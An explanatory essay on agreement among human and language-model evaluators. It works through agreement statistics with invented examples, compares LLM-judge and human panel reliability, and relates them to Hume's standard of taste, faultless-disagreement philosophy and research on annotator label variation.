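# Evaluator agreement in codified and subjective tasks: when knowledge brings judges together and when it divides them

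## What evaluator agreement measures

Evaluator agreement is the degree to which people or language models judging the same work reach the same verdicts. It matters wherever a result depends on judgement, such as when several teachers mark one examination, several referees read one paper, or a company uses one language model to score another's answers. How much agreement to expect depends on the work. Two teachers marking a pupil's answer to 17 × 24 will both mark 408 right and anything else wrong. If the same teachers rank ten short stories, their rankings will probably differ, even if neither has made a mistake.

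Learning more about fiction might make Ruth's and Omar's lists converge, but it would also give the two readers more grounds to differ. The effect of knowledge on agreement is therefore an open question, and the answer may vary with the kind of task.

In this report, an evaluator, or judge, is any person or language model that scores, ranks or labels a piece of work. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text that another model wrote.

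### From exact answers to matters of taste

The multiplication is an exact-answer task, meaning that a grader can check the result against one correct answer or with a mechanical test, such as running a computer program to see whether it returns the right output. A codified domain has explicit, widely taught standards of good work, even where no single answer is correct. Two sound legal briefs for the same client can differ in almost every sentence, yet experienced lawyers will tend to fault the same missing precedent in a bad one. In a subjective domain, competent evaluators may apply different standards, as when Ruth values plot and Omar values prose, and nobody has established any of these standards as the correct one.

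These are points on a range, and one piece of work can span all of it. A film review names a director and gives a running time, which an editor can look up. It follows or breaks conventions of the trade, such as keeping the ending secret. It also has a voice and a verdict, which the editor judges by taste. Two editors who give the review 6 and 8 out of 10 may disagree about any of these, and the overall scores don't show which.

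In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar range in data labelling. At one extreme, all the labellers of a set of examples are trying to hit a single shared truth, while at the other, each has a stable truth of their own. The researchers expect most real tasks to fall in between.

### Counting matches

Suppose Ruth and Omar sort twenty stories for a magazine into "accept" and "reject", with this result:

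| | Omar accepts | Omar rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth accepts** | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| **Ruth rejects** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the verdicts match: 14 + 2 out of 20, or 80 per cent. That sounds respectable, but both judges accept most of what they read, and two people who did so at random would also match fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

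κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each label. Ruth and Omar each accept 80 per cent of the stories. By chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

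There is no firm answer to whether a kappa of 0.38 is good or bad. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics for language research, notes that the customary labels ("fair", "moderate", "substantial") rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts. He also urges researchers to report a confidence interval. The usual large-sample formula, though unreliable with so few items, gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so twenty stories are far too few to establish anything about Ruth and Omar.

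Krippendorff's alpha works from the other side, by counting disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement that chance alone would produce. To get Dₑ, one pools all forty verdicts (32 accepts and 8 rejects) and finds the probability that two of them, drawn at random, differ. It is 0.328. The observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha comes to 0.39, very close to kappa. The attraction of alpha is its flexibility. It copes with any number of judges and with gaps where a judge skipped an item, and on a numerical scale a researcher can make a disagreement of four points weigh more than a disagreement of one.

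### Scores, and the judge who is always two points higher

Exact matches are rare when judges give scores out of ten, so most researchers use correlation instead. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It doesn't show whether one judge scores consistently higher than another. If Omar gives three stories 3, 4 and 5, and Ruth gives the same stories 5, 6 and 7, their scores have a correlation of 1.0 even though they disagree on every story's score.

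The intraclass correlation (ICC) has versions that separate these two facts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variance of interest is the real spread between items. The consistency version counts only the unsystematic scatter in the scores as unwanted, so Ruth and Omar get 1.0 again. The absolute-agreement version also counts the variance between the judges' average levels. In the example, the items have a variance of 1 and the judges' levels a variance of 2, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, because a consistency figure well above the absolute-agreement one is a sign that some judges score systematically higher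 than others.

Which version to trust depends on how the scores will be used. If the magazine prints only the best story of the three, the two-point gap doesn't affect the choice. If it prints everything that scores 6 or more, Ruth would publish two stories and Omar none. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of faces, between ranking them and selecting those above a fixed score.

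It is harder to tell whether the gap between judges' ratings reflects a real difference of opinion. In *Once More*, a study of how far people share a taste in faces, Hönekopp (2006) imagines a judge called Jessica who ranks three faces in the same order as the average judge but rates each one two points lower. She may simply use the scale differently, or she may like all three faces less and turn down a date that another judge would accept. Hönekopp could find no definite answer and reported his results under both interpretations, which seems right.

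### What judges share, what is their own, and what passes

None of these coefficients explains why two judges differ. For that it helps to take a score apart. Apart from the judge's general leniency (Ruth's extra two points), which shifts all of that judge's scores equally and so leaves the correlation alone, differences between the scores that a judge gives to various items have three sources:

- **S, the shared component:** variation that the judges have in common. Most readers rate this story above that one.
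- **P, the personal component:** variation that is stable within one judge but differs between judges. Omar rates a plotless but well-written story high, and would do so again next month.
- **N, passing noise:** variation that changes when the same judge scores the same item again, because of tiredness, a distraction, or a coin-flip between 6 and 7.

S, P and N stand for the variances of these parts across items. The total variance of one judge's scores is then S + P + N. Two judges' scores vary together only through the part that they share, so their covariance is S, and the correlation to expect between them is

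r = S / (S + P + N).

The formula assumes that S, P and N are the same size for both judges and that neither judge stretches the scale more than the other. It also assumes that Omar's personal component is unrelated to Ruth's, that noise in one judgement is unrelated to noise in another, and that the three parts don't depend on one another. Real judges break these assumptions. If Ruth and Omar trained under the same teacher, their personal leanings will overlap, and they will agree more than the formula predicts from S in the wider population of readers. With a small set of items, the actual correlation will also vary around the expected one.

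In the formula, agreement can be low because P is large or because N is large. If S = 4, P = 3 and N = 1, two judges will correlate at 4/8, or 0.50, mostly because they have firm and differing views. They will also correlate at 0.50 when S = 4, P = 0 and N = 4, but here they have the same view and express it carelessly. Extra knowledge could therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on which component it enlarges.

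Having each judge score the items twice distinguishes these cases. A judge's two rounds share both S and P, so they should correlate at (S + P) / (S + P + N), provided the judge does not simply remember the earlier scores. The correlation is 0.88 for the judges with firm views and 0.50 for the careless ones. Hönekopp describes a hypothetical experiment in which judges correlate at 0.40 both with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Everything stable in those judgements is shared, so they contain no private taste. In his real experiments with repeated ratings of faces, private taste influenced ratings about as much as shared taste.

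Most studies collect only one round of ratings, so they can't separate the personal part from the noise and must treat both as a single remainder. Liljequist and colleagues deliberately merge the two in their model. This loses little for a clinical measurement, but it hides the distinction that matters most for understanding why judges disagree.

Chew and colleagues found that the apparent source of labelling errors depended on how they defined an error. In their data, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same people reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between people (standard deviations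 of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). When they counted a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it, error rates varied far more between people than between items (1.19 and 0.05). The estimates of how much people differ are rough because there were only four people.

P can reflect lasting mistakes as well as taste. A teacher who wrongly believes that no sentence may end with a preposition will mark such sentences down every time, and that error counts toward P just as Omar's love of good prose does. Repeating the test separates stable disagreement from noise, but it can't show whether the disagreement comes from a defensible standard or a stable mistake.

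### Panels look more reliable than their members

Many published figures describe the average of a panel, and averaging shrinks everything that the judges do not share. For a panel of k judges, the expected correlation with another panel of the same size is S / (S + (P + N)/k). In Hönekopp's example, eighty judges who correlate with one another at only 0.10 yield a Cronbach's alpha, a common index of the reliability of an average, of 0.90. Their average is a trustworthy estimate of what the whole population of judges would think, even though any two of them barely agree.

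*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve graduate students with six older language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On a benchmark about how similar two sentences are in meaning, which the paper classes as objective-like, panel reliability on a 0–5 scale was 0.978 for the people and 0.969 for the models. On news summaries, which it classes as subjective, reliability was 0.930 for the people and 0.573 for the models.

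The human panel seems hardly troubled by the move to a subjective task. But it is a panel of twelve. If these figures are the reliabilities of panel averages, as the wording of the study suggests, one can run the formula backwards and estimate the agreement between single judges:

| Task | Two people | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | about 0.79 | about 0.84 |
| Summaries | about 0.53 | about 0.18 |

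The people disagreed considerably on the summaries, but the models disagreed much more. The difference in panel size accounts for only part of the gap between 0.930 and 0.573.

### When the items are too much alike

S depends on the items as well as the judges. If the stories are all about equally good, S is small and the correlation will be low no matter how carefully Ruth and Omar read, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

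Suppose a magazine's unsorted post gives S = 4, P = 1 and N = 1. The expected correlation is 4/6, or 0.67. An assistant then throws out the weak stories and the very best go straight to print, leaving a middling pile with S = 1. The correlation drops to 1/3, although Ruth and Omar judge just as they did before. The typical gap between their scores for a story, measured as a standard deviation, is two points in both piles. The absolute-agreement ICC also depends on how widely the stories vary. Ruth's constant two-point lead gave an ICC of 0.33 when Omar's scores were 3, 4 and 5. With the same lead, the ICC would have been 0.67 if his scores had been 2, 4 and 6.

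Kappa also depends on the share of items the judges accept, even when their percentage agreement stays the same. Ruth and Omar matched on 80 per cent of a pile that both mostly accepted, and their kappa was 0.38. On a pile where each accepted half, with eight joint acceptances, eight joint rejections and again four disagreements, they would still match on 80 per cent, but kappa would be 0.60.

Li and colleagues' figures seem to include a real example. They compared the average human score with the average model score, again on the 0–5 scale. For sentence similarity, the ICC was 0.905 and the mean gap between the two averages was 10.2 per cent of the scale. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ICC was only 0.517, yet the mean gap was smaller, at 8.5 per cent. Unless a few of the MT-Bench gaps were very large, the MT-Bench answers must have differed less from one another in score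 than the sentence-similarity items did.

Agreement coefficients usually fall when the items being judged are close in quality, which seriously complicates comparisons between fields. A set of arithmetic answers includes some that are plainly right and others that are plainly wrong, while a set of published stories has already been selected by editors. Part of the difference in agreement comes from that selection and would remain even if readers of fiction shared every standard. Some methodologists distinguish reliability from agreement. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a plan for a review of methods in health, psychology and education, uses "reliability" for the ability to tell items apart and "agreement" for how nearly identical the scores are. The safest course is to compare judges on the same items and to report the typical gap in points between their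 scores alongside the coefficient.

### Agreement is not validity

A score is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Judges can agree perfectly on scores that are not valid. If Ruth and Omar use an answer key with a misprint, they will mark the same correct answers wrong, with a kappa of 1. If they have to grade two hundred essays in an evening, both may start rewarding length. Their scores will then correlate well, because S contains whatever the judges share, whether insights or shortcuts. James warns that this sort of agreement can come from guidelines that oversimplify the task, deadlines that push people towards superficial judgements, and groups of experts so alike that they have the same biases. He adds that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material, in which case the data may be sound.

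Li and colleagues report a case in which human and model judges each agreed among themselves but diverged from the other group. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, panel reliability was 0.881 for the people and 0.820 for the models. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was only 0.565, and the mean gap, 15.7 per cent of the scale, was the widest on any of the six benchmarks. Restriction of range therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement. One panel may have been stricter throughout, or the panels may have rewarded different things, but high reliability within each panel did not guarantee that either had measured truthfulness.

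If the answer key for an exact-answer task is wrong, someone can redo the sum and correct the key. Short stories have no answer key, so it is tempting to use agreement as a substitute. James recommends that researchers publish evidence of validity alongside the coefficient, such as a comparison with an outside reference or examples of cases the judges found ambiguous.

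## Two opposed readings of disagreement: error or legitimate difference

When Ruth gives a story 8 out of 10 and Omar gives it 4, the magazine's editor can conclude that at least one of them misjudged it, and that more careful or better-read judges would have given closer scores. Or the editor can conclude that both read it well but want different things from a story. Few people hold either view without exceptions. They differ over how much of the disagreement between competent judges is error, and therefore over how more knowledge would affect it.

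### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic argument for error in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He first presents the opposing case, that a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing outside the person who has it, so it can't be false, and a thousand readers may have a thousand different feelings about one poem and all be right. Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in objects, but he points out that nobody really believes all tastes are equal. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People appeal to the equality of tastes, he says, when the works are nearly equal. This fits the arithmetic of agreement coefficients, which fall when the items are close in quality. Taste may seem lawless partly because people mostly argue about close cases.

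In Hume's account, certain qualities in a work are naturally suited to please people, and when a reader feels nothing, something has usually got in the way, as when a fever stops someone from judging flavours. Hume illustrates what a good judge has that others lack with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom, which explains both tastes.

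Even Hume's favourite illustration of skill doesn't show skilled judges giving identical verdicts. The kinsmen gave different reports, and both were correct but incomplete, since each had tasted only half of what was there. The people who laughed at them were wrong, even though they agreed with one another.

In Hume's wine-tasting story, a key found at the bottom of the barrel proves the tasters right. A poem offers no such physical proof, so Hume relies instead on general rules drawn from what has pleased people in many countries and ages. To correct a bad critic, one states a principle, gets him to admit that it works in examples he enjoys, and then shows that it applies to the case where he felt nothing. If he follows the argument, he has to conclude that the fault is his.

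Hume lists five qualifications for a true judge, and most of them correspond to something in the division of scores into shared, personal and passing parts:

- **Practice** includes reading the same work more than once. It clears away the "flutter or hurry of thought" of a first reading, which is passing noise.
- **Comparison** teaches a judge how good things can get. Someone who has heard only crude ballads will admire a crude ballad, and two people with different narrow experience will place the same work at different points on the scale.
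- **Freedom from prejudice** stops a critic from favouring a friend or condemning a foreign play for its foreignness. Such leanings can last for years, so they belong to the personal component, but Hume treats them as plain faults.
- **Delicacy** is the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture, as the wine tasters did.
- **Good sense** lets a reader see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.

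Few critics have all five qualities, but Hume holds that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste. On this view, knowledge brings judges together by removing the sources of their disagreement.

The theory would be empty if critics qualified as true judges by agreeing with one another. Hume replied that a person's good sense or freedom from prejudice is a question of fact that people can argue over with evidence. His claim is therefore testable in principle, since one could choose critics by the five marks, without looking at their verdicts, and then see whether the verdicts converge. Hume did not run this test. His evidence is the long survival of a few authors, such as Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classics are the works on which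 agreement happened to last, and because schools teach people to admire them.

It is also unclear whether Hume thinks the critics' joint verdict makes a work good or is only the best evidence that it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings of his position. If the verdict is only evidence, even true judges could be jointly mistaken.

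### Agreement as a test of expertise

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in *Expert Judgment* (1974) that agreement with other experts is a necessary condition of being one. For example, if a tissue sample shows disease of a definite severity, two pathologists who both read it correctly must give the same answer. When they differ, at least one of them is wrong, and if they differ often, at least one is not an expert at this task, regardless of credentials.

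The argument is valid, but it assumes there is one correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for tissue samples. Ruth and Omar's editor wants to know whether it also holds for short stories, and Einhorn's condition can't show this because it depends on the same assumption.

Decision researchers nevertheless tended to carry the expectation from one kind of task to another. The psychologist James Shanteau observed that they often seem perplexed when experts disagree strongly and consistently, although earlier writers had regarded disagreement as necessary. He and his colleague David Weiss also objected to using consensus as a measure of skill, because people can agree on poor answers, as the crowd around the wine cask did.

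Evidence from forecasting supports them. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined experts' estimates of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. This is compatible with Einhorn's view that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for expertise, since perfect forecasters would still agree perfectly. But it does mean that an organisation shouldn't choose a panel because its members agree most.

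Weiss and Shanteau's alternative, set out in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), needs neither a correct answer nor a second judge. They start from two things that any good judge must do. The judge must discriminate, giving different responses to different cases, and must be consistent, treating similar cases alike. Their index, called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau or CWS index, is a ratio:

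CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

For numerical scores, a researcher can have each judge score every item twice and then divide the mean square between items by the mean square between repeated scores of the same item. (A mean square is an estimate of variance.) Here are Ruth and Omar reading three stories twice:

| Story | Ruth's two scores | Omar's two scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 4, 6 |
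| B | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 9 | 5, 7 |

Ruth and Omar are equally consistent, each with a mean square between repeats of 1.33. But Ruth's average scores are 2, 5 and 8, which gives a mean square between stories of 18, while Omar's are 5, 5 and 6, which gives only 0.67. Her index is 18 / 1.33, or 13.5, and his is 0.5. Dividing one mean square by the other penalises judges who give every story a 5, because they don't discriminate, as well as judges who score at random, because they can't repeat their scores.

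When each judge scores everything twice, the expected ratio is roughly (N + 2(S + P)) / N, so the shared component S and the personal component P count equally. The CWS index can therefore distinguish the two earlier pairs of judges, which Einhorn's test cannot do because both pairs correlated at 0.50. The judges with firm views (S = 4, P = 3, N = 1) would have an index of about 15, and the careless ones (S = 4, P = 0, N = 4) about 3.

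The index can't detect a judge who consistently measures the wrong thing. A reader who scored stories by page count would never waver, and the ratio would be infinite. A high score is therefore necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, as with agreement in Einhorn's account. The empirical record is also mixed. Weiss and Shanteau's article presented two studies in which the index distinguished experts from others. But in the first of the two studies in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no significant difference between the scores of qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk in weather scenarios. Flight experience was also unrelated to the score. Perhaps the geography students knew enough about weather to do the task well, or perhaps they applied some simple rule as steadily as the pilots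 applied their training, but the index alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Disagreement as noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the fullest modern case against disagreement in *Noise* (2021). They study judgement in organisations such as courts, hospitals and insurance companies, where any of several professionals might handle a case and the person affected does not choose which one. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should be identical. For example, a defendant may receive a harsher sentence because the case was assigned by chance to a severe judge rather than a lenient one.

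They divide this variability into parts. Level noise is the difference between judges' average severity, like Ruth's constant two extra points. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases after one allows for their severity. Some of it is stable, as with a judge who is generally lenient but hard on fraud. The rest is occasion noise, the effect of mood, fatigue or whatever case came before. The parts add up as variances:

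system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

The last two correspond to what the earlier analysis called the personal component and passing noise. The book discusses a study in which 208 American federal judges set prison terms for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average term was 7.0 years. Level noise had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, as did pattern noise, which here includes any occasion noise. Together they make system noise of about 3.4 years, the square root of 2.4² + 2.4². Differences in the judges' overall severity therefore account for only half of the variance, because the judges also disagreed about which offenders deserved longer terms.

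Kahneman and colleagues compare measuring noise to looking at a shooting target from behind, where an observer can't see the bullseye but can see how widely the shots have scattered. Likewise, an organisation can measure noise without knowing any correct answers. But scatter counts as error only if everyone was aiming at the same point, and the whole approach depends on that assumption.

*Noise* recommends, among other remedies, averaging independent judgements, splitting a complex assessment into separate parts, and giving everyone a common scale with clear reference cases. It also argues that well-trained judges are less noisy. All of this seems right for insurance premiums. But Kahneman and colleagues explicitly set matters of taste aside and don't want film critics to agree. The book therefore gives little basis for deciding whether Omar's fondness for good prose is an error. Its equation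 would count that fondness as stable pattern noise whether or not it was legitimate.

### Hume's two exceptions

Hume himself thought that some disagreement would outlast every correction. After describing his true judges, he names two sources of variation that are "entirely blameless on both sides", one of which is temperament. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty, and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some readers are strict about blemishes, while others will pardon twenty absurdities for one moving passage. Some love concise writing and others ornate. Hume thinks a critic is wrong to admire only one style and condemn the rest, but he sees no error in merely preferring one, because there is no standard by which to decide between such preferences.

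The other exception is the manners of an age or country. Readers respond more warmly to characters who live as they do. Hume's example is a comedy by the Roman playwright Terence whose heroine is central to the plot but never appears on stage. English and French audiences found this unsatisfying, although it suited the customs of the ancient world. Hume grants that knowledge helps a little, since a learned reader can make allowances for strange manners that a general audience can't.

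Hume does not extend the same tolerance to morals. He considers it a real defect in a poem to describe cruelty without any sign of disapproval, and he refuses to adjust his feelings to suit. A modern reader might attribute some of those cases to the manners of an age, so people can also disagree about which differences are blameless and which are faults.

Hume says that the two exceptions will alter degrees of praise and blame but won't confuse the boundary between beauty and deformity. If he is right, two ideal judges reading Ruth and Omar's pile would throw out the same bad stories and then argue about the order of the good ones. Their correlation would be high on the whole pile and low on the shortlist.

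If practice removes errors but not differences in temperament, total disagreement falls, while a growing share of what remains is blameless. Hume's theory therefore allows more legitimate difference than his phrase about a single "true standard" suggests. He needed only one standard for most works, and that standard could still leave room for people to have favourites.

### Can two judges disagree with neither at fault?

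In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel defined blameless disagreement as a case in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to prove this impossible. Ruth believes that a story is good, and Omar believes that it isn't. If the story is good, Omar's belief is false, and if it isn't, Ruth's is. Either way, one of them has a false belief, and having a false belief is a mistake.

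Kölbel rejects the final step. He argues that in some subjects a proposition can be true from one perspective and false from another, and that a person makes a mistake only by believing something false from his or her own perspective. Ruth's and Omar's perspectives include their own standards for fiction, so they can disagree without either being mistaken. Either could still make a mistake, for instance by missing a twist that would have changed the verdict by his or her own standards.

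The usual objection is that this leaves Ruth and Omar nothing to disagree about. It applies most obviously to a cruder view, on which "the story is good" means "the story meets my standards". On that view, Ruth and Omar would no more contradict each other than two people would if one said "I'm hungry" and the other said "I'm not". Kölbel avoids this problem because, in his account, they take opposite attitudes to the same proposition. But that may not be enough for disagreement. Some philosophers hold that "it is raining" expresses a single proposition that can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. If Ruth believes it on Monday and Omar rejects it on Tuesday, they have not disagreed.

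John MacFarlane, who developed the best-known version of relativism about taste in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), has an answer to this. Anyone can look back on the rain example and say that both beliefs were accurate, but nobody can say that about the story example. Ruth applies her own standard to both beliefs, and by that standard only one of them can be accurate. Omar does the same with his standard and gets the opposite result. MacFarlane considers this a real disagreement because there is no standpoint from which both beliefs are accurate.

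This preserves the disagreement but weakens the sense in which it is "faultless". Ruth can consistently say that Omar formed his belief properly, given what he likes, but not that it is as accurate as her own. MacFarlane is therefore wary of the phrase "faultless disagreement". Someone who believes in objective literary merit could also accept that Omar is faultless in this weaker sense, since a careful judge can be blameless and still be wrong, like a doctor who reads the evidence properly and reaches a false diagnosis.

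Other replies locate the conflict in something other than the truth of what people say. Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, a clash between what people want. Ruth and Omar disagree about whether to give the story the magazine's one free page, and they can't both have their way. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) suggest that many such disputes are negotiations over which standard to use. When Omar insists that the story is good, he may be urging the magazine to care more about prose.

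These replies explain why editors keep arguing after they have recognised that their tastes differ. They still have to choose which piece to publish, and the magazine's purpose may give them reasons to prefer one standard to another. But the philosophical debate is about whether faultless disagreement is possible, and it doesn't show that any particular disagreement is faultless. People who have simply misread a story often say that the disagreement is a matter of taste.

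### From noise in the labels to a value in itself

Researchers who build datasets for language technology came to a similar dispute through more practical work. They pay people, called annotators, to label examples so that a program can learn from them. For decades, they usually collected a few labels for each example, kept the majority's choice as the "gold" label, and treated the rest as mistakes.

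Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this custom in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They listed seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that each example has one true label, that disagreement is bad, and that experts are always better annotators than lay people. In part of their own work, annotators read sentences from medical texts and identified the relation between two terms, such as a treatment and a disease. Some of these sentences were vague, and others supported more than one relation. Aroyo and Welty argued that detailed guidelines could make people choose the same label for such a sentence without making the sentence clearer.

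In the paper's CrowdTruth framework, a disagreement may come from the annotator, the sentence or the set of available labels, and the pattern across many examples helps to show which. The likely source is the annotator when one person differs from everyone else on sentence after sentence, and the sentence when it divides people who usually agree. The framework therefore does not treat every label as equally good, which is a more careful position than the paper's title suggests. However, a lone annotator with unusual insight would also look like a bad one.

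Barbara Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that are plausible and informative, as distinct from mistakes. She chose "variation" because "disagreement" tends to suggest that someone is wrong. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe how researchers first discarded this variation as noise and then learned to use it as a signal that improves their models. They recommend a third step, preserving variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German).

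Xu and colleagues discuss preference datasets, in which people say which of several model answers they prefer and developers train language models on the results. One annotator may want a short answer and another a sympathetic one. They cite an analysis of two such datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples. According to that analysis, pure annotation error should account for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. If these estimates are right, a developer who treats every minority label as a mistake will usually be wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish each annotator's choices rather than an average, and that they recruit annotators as carefully as a survey organisation recruits respondents.

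The claim that most of the variation is not error is factual, and supporting it depends on recognising errors reliably, which Xu and colleagues admit remains a practical challenge. The claim that developers should preserve legitimate variation for its own sake is a value judgement and needs a separate argument. Someone could accept it and still think that most of the disagreement in a given dataset comes from mistakes by tired evaluators.

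Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that the case for legitimate disagreement can easily become circular. Researchers see that labels vary and infer that the task is subjective, then attribute the variation to legitimate differences because the task is subjective. Gruber and colleagues prefer to start with the neutral term "label variation" and assume that any set of labels may contain both signal and error. They complain that much of the work sympathetic to human variation blurs the two. The older, opposite mistake was to assume a single truth and count every departure from it as noise.

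### What the judges were told to do

Knowing what the annotators were asked to do resolves some of the dispute. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive instructions. The prescriptive approach asks annotators to apply the researcher's standard regardless of their own views, while the descriptive approach asks for those views.

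The same disagreement between annotators can be an error or a legitimate difference, depending on their instructions. For example, one annotator might label a social media post saying that all landlords belong at the bottom of the sea as hate speech, while another does not. If the instructions define hate speech as an attack on people for their race, religion, sex or disability, the first annotator has made an error, however sincerely the post offended her, because landlords are not on the list. If the instructions instead ask, "Do you personally find this post hateful?", both annotators have done what the researcher asked, and their disagreement is part of the result.

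Low agreement therefore means different things under the two approaches. With prescriptive instructions, it shows a problem with an annotator or with the rules, which may be too vague to apply. With descriptive instructions, it may accurately reflect differences of opinion, though annotators can still make mistakes. For example, someone who misread "landlords" as "islanders" has not given a useful opinion about the post.

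In their experiment on hateful posts, Röttger and colleagues found much higher agreement among annotators who had received detailed rules than among those who gave their personal views. The rules had replaced a question about the annotator's reaction with a question about whether a post fit a definition, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they made anyone a better judge of hatefulness.

A prescriptive instruction imposes a single standard only if it is specific. Hume noticed that all speakers of a language seem to agree in praising "elegance" and "simplicity" in writing, but that critics disagree about particular works because they mean different things by those words. If an editor tells Ruth and Omar to reward elegance, each will probably keep using the standard they already had.

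The worst option is not to tell judges whether to apply a general standard or report their own taste. If a researcher just asks people or language models to "rate the quality of this story from 1 to 10", some will try to guess the general standard and others will report what they like. Nobody can then tell whether a difference between their ratings is an error. Choosing one interpretation afterwards doesn't help much, because the judges were not all answering the same question.

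An institution that must reach a single decision can still keep a record of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and records the dissenting opinions alongside it. The magazine could similarly print the story and keep a note of Omar's objections, which might be useful when readers' letters arrive.

### Where the two readings make different predictions

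Instructions can settle which standard applies to a task, but they can't show how knowledge affects people who are free to use their own standards. The two readings imply different effects, and they differ on at least three questions of fact.

Hume and Einhorn would expect expertise to bring judges together, apart from Hume's exceptions, while a defender of legitimate difference can expect knowledge to give people more to differ about. Comparisons of expert and lay readers bear directly on this question, but finding that experts agree more, or less, won't be decisive without an explanation of why. Experts may converge because they have learned to see more, or because they all learned the same prejudices from the same teachers.

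Divergence is ambiguous too. *Experts learn to disagree* describes a mathematical model in which experience drives experts apart, because the feedback they receive depends on what they decide. For example, two new editors might differ slightly about ghost stories. One accepts a few and finds out how readers respond, while the other rejects them all and never learns whether she was right. After ten years of experience, their opinions may be further apart than when they started. In the model, opinions can also drift towards whichever option brings less feedback. An editor whose opinion drifted this way would have a firm and distinctive view that she had never properly tested, and defenders of legitimate difference do not have that kind of expert in mind.

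**Is the disagreement stable?** If Ruth and Omar would swap scores next week, their disagreement probably doesn't come from different standards. The table below uses invented figures to show how much a measure of agreement can miss. It compares a group of beginners with two possible results of a course in fiction.

| | S | P | N | Correlation between two judges | Correlation of a judge with himself or herself |
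|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| After the course, if it mainly removes error | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| After the course, if it mainly sharpens personal standards | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

In the last row, each judge became far more consistent after the course, but in a different direction from the others. A researcher who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that the course had taught nothing.

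Stability is an imperfect sign of legitimate difference, since a blind spot can last a lifetime. Inconsistent answers are also not always careless. Gruber and colleagues distinguish subjective items, on which each annotator may answer the same way every time while the group stays divided, from ambiguous ones, on which even a careful annotator may answer differently on different occasions because the item supports both readings. Stability also depends on the interval over which it is measured. Hume's reader who moves from Ovid to Horace has a preference that would look stable over a month but unstable over twenty years.

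**Does the disagreement survive the correction of mistakes?** This seems the most informative of the three questions. Suppose Omar gave the story 4 because he thought nothing foreshadowed the ending, and Ruth shows him the clue on the second page. If he raises his score to 7, most of the gap came from an oversight. If he accepts the clue but stays at 4 because he still finds the prose wooden, the case for a difference in standards is much stronger. People sometimes abandon their own verdicts on a second look, as the annotators studied by Chew and colleagues did.

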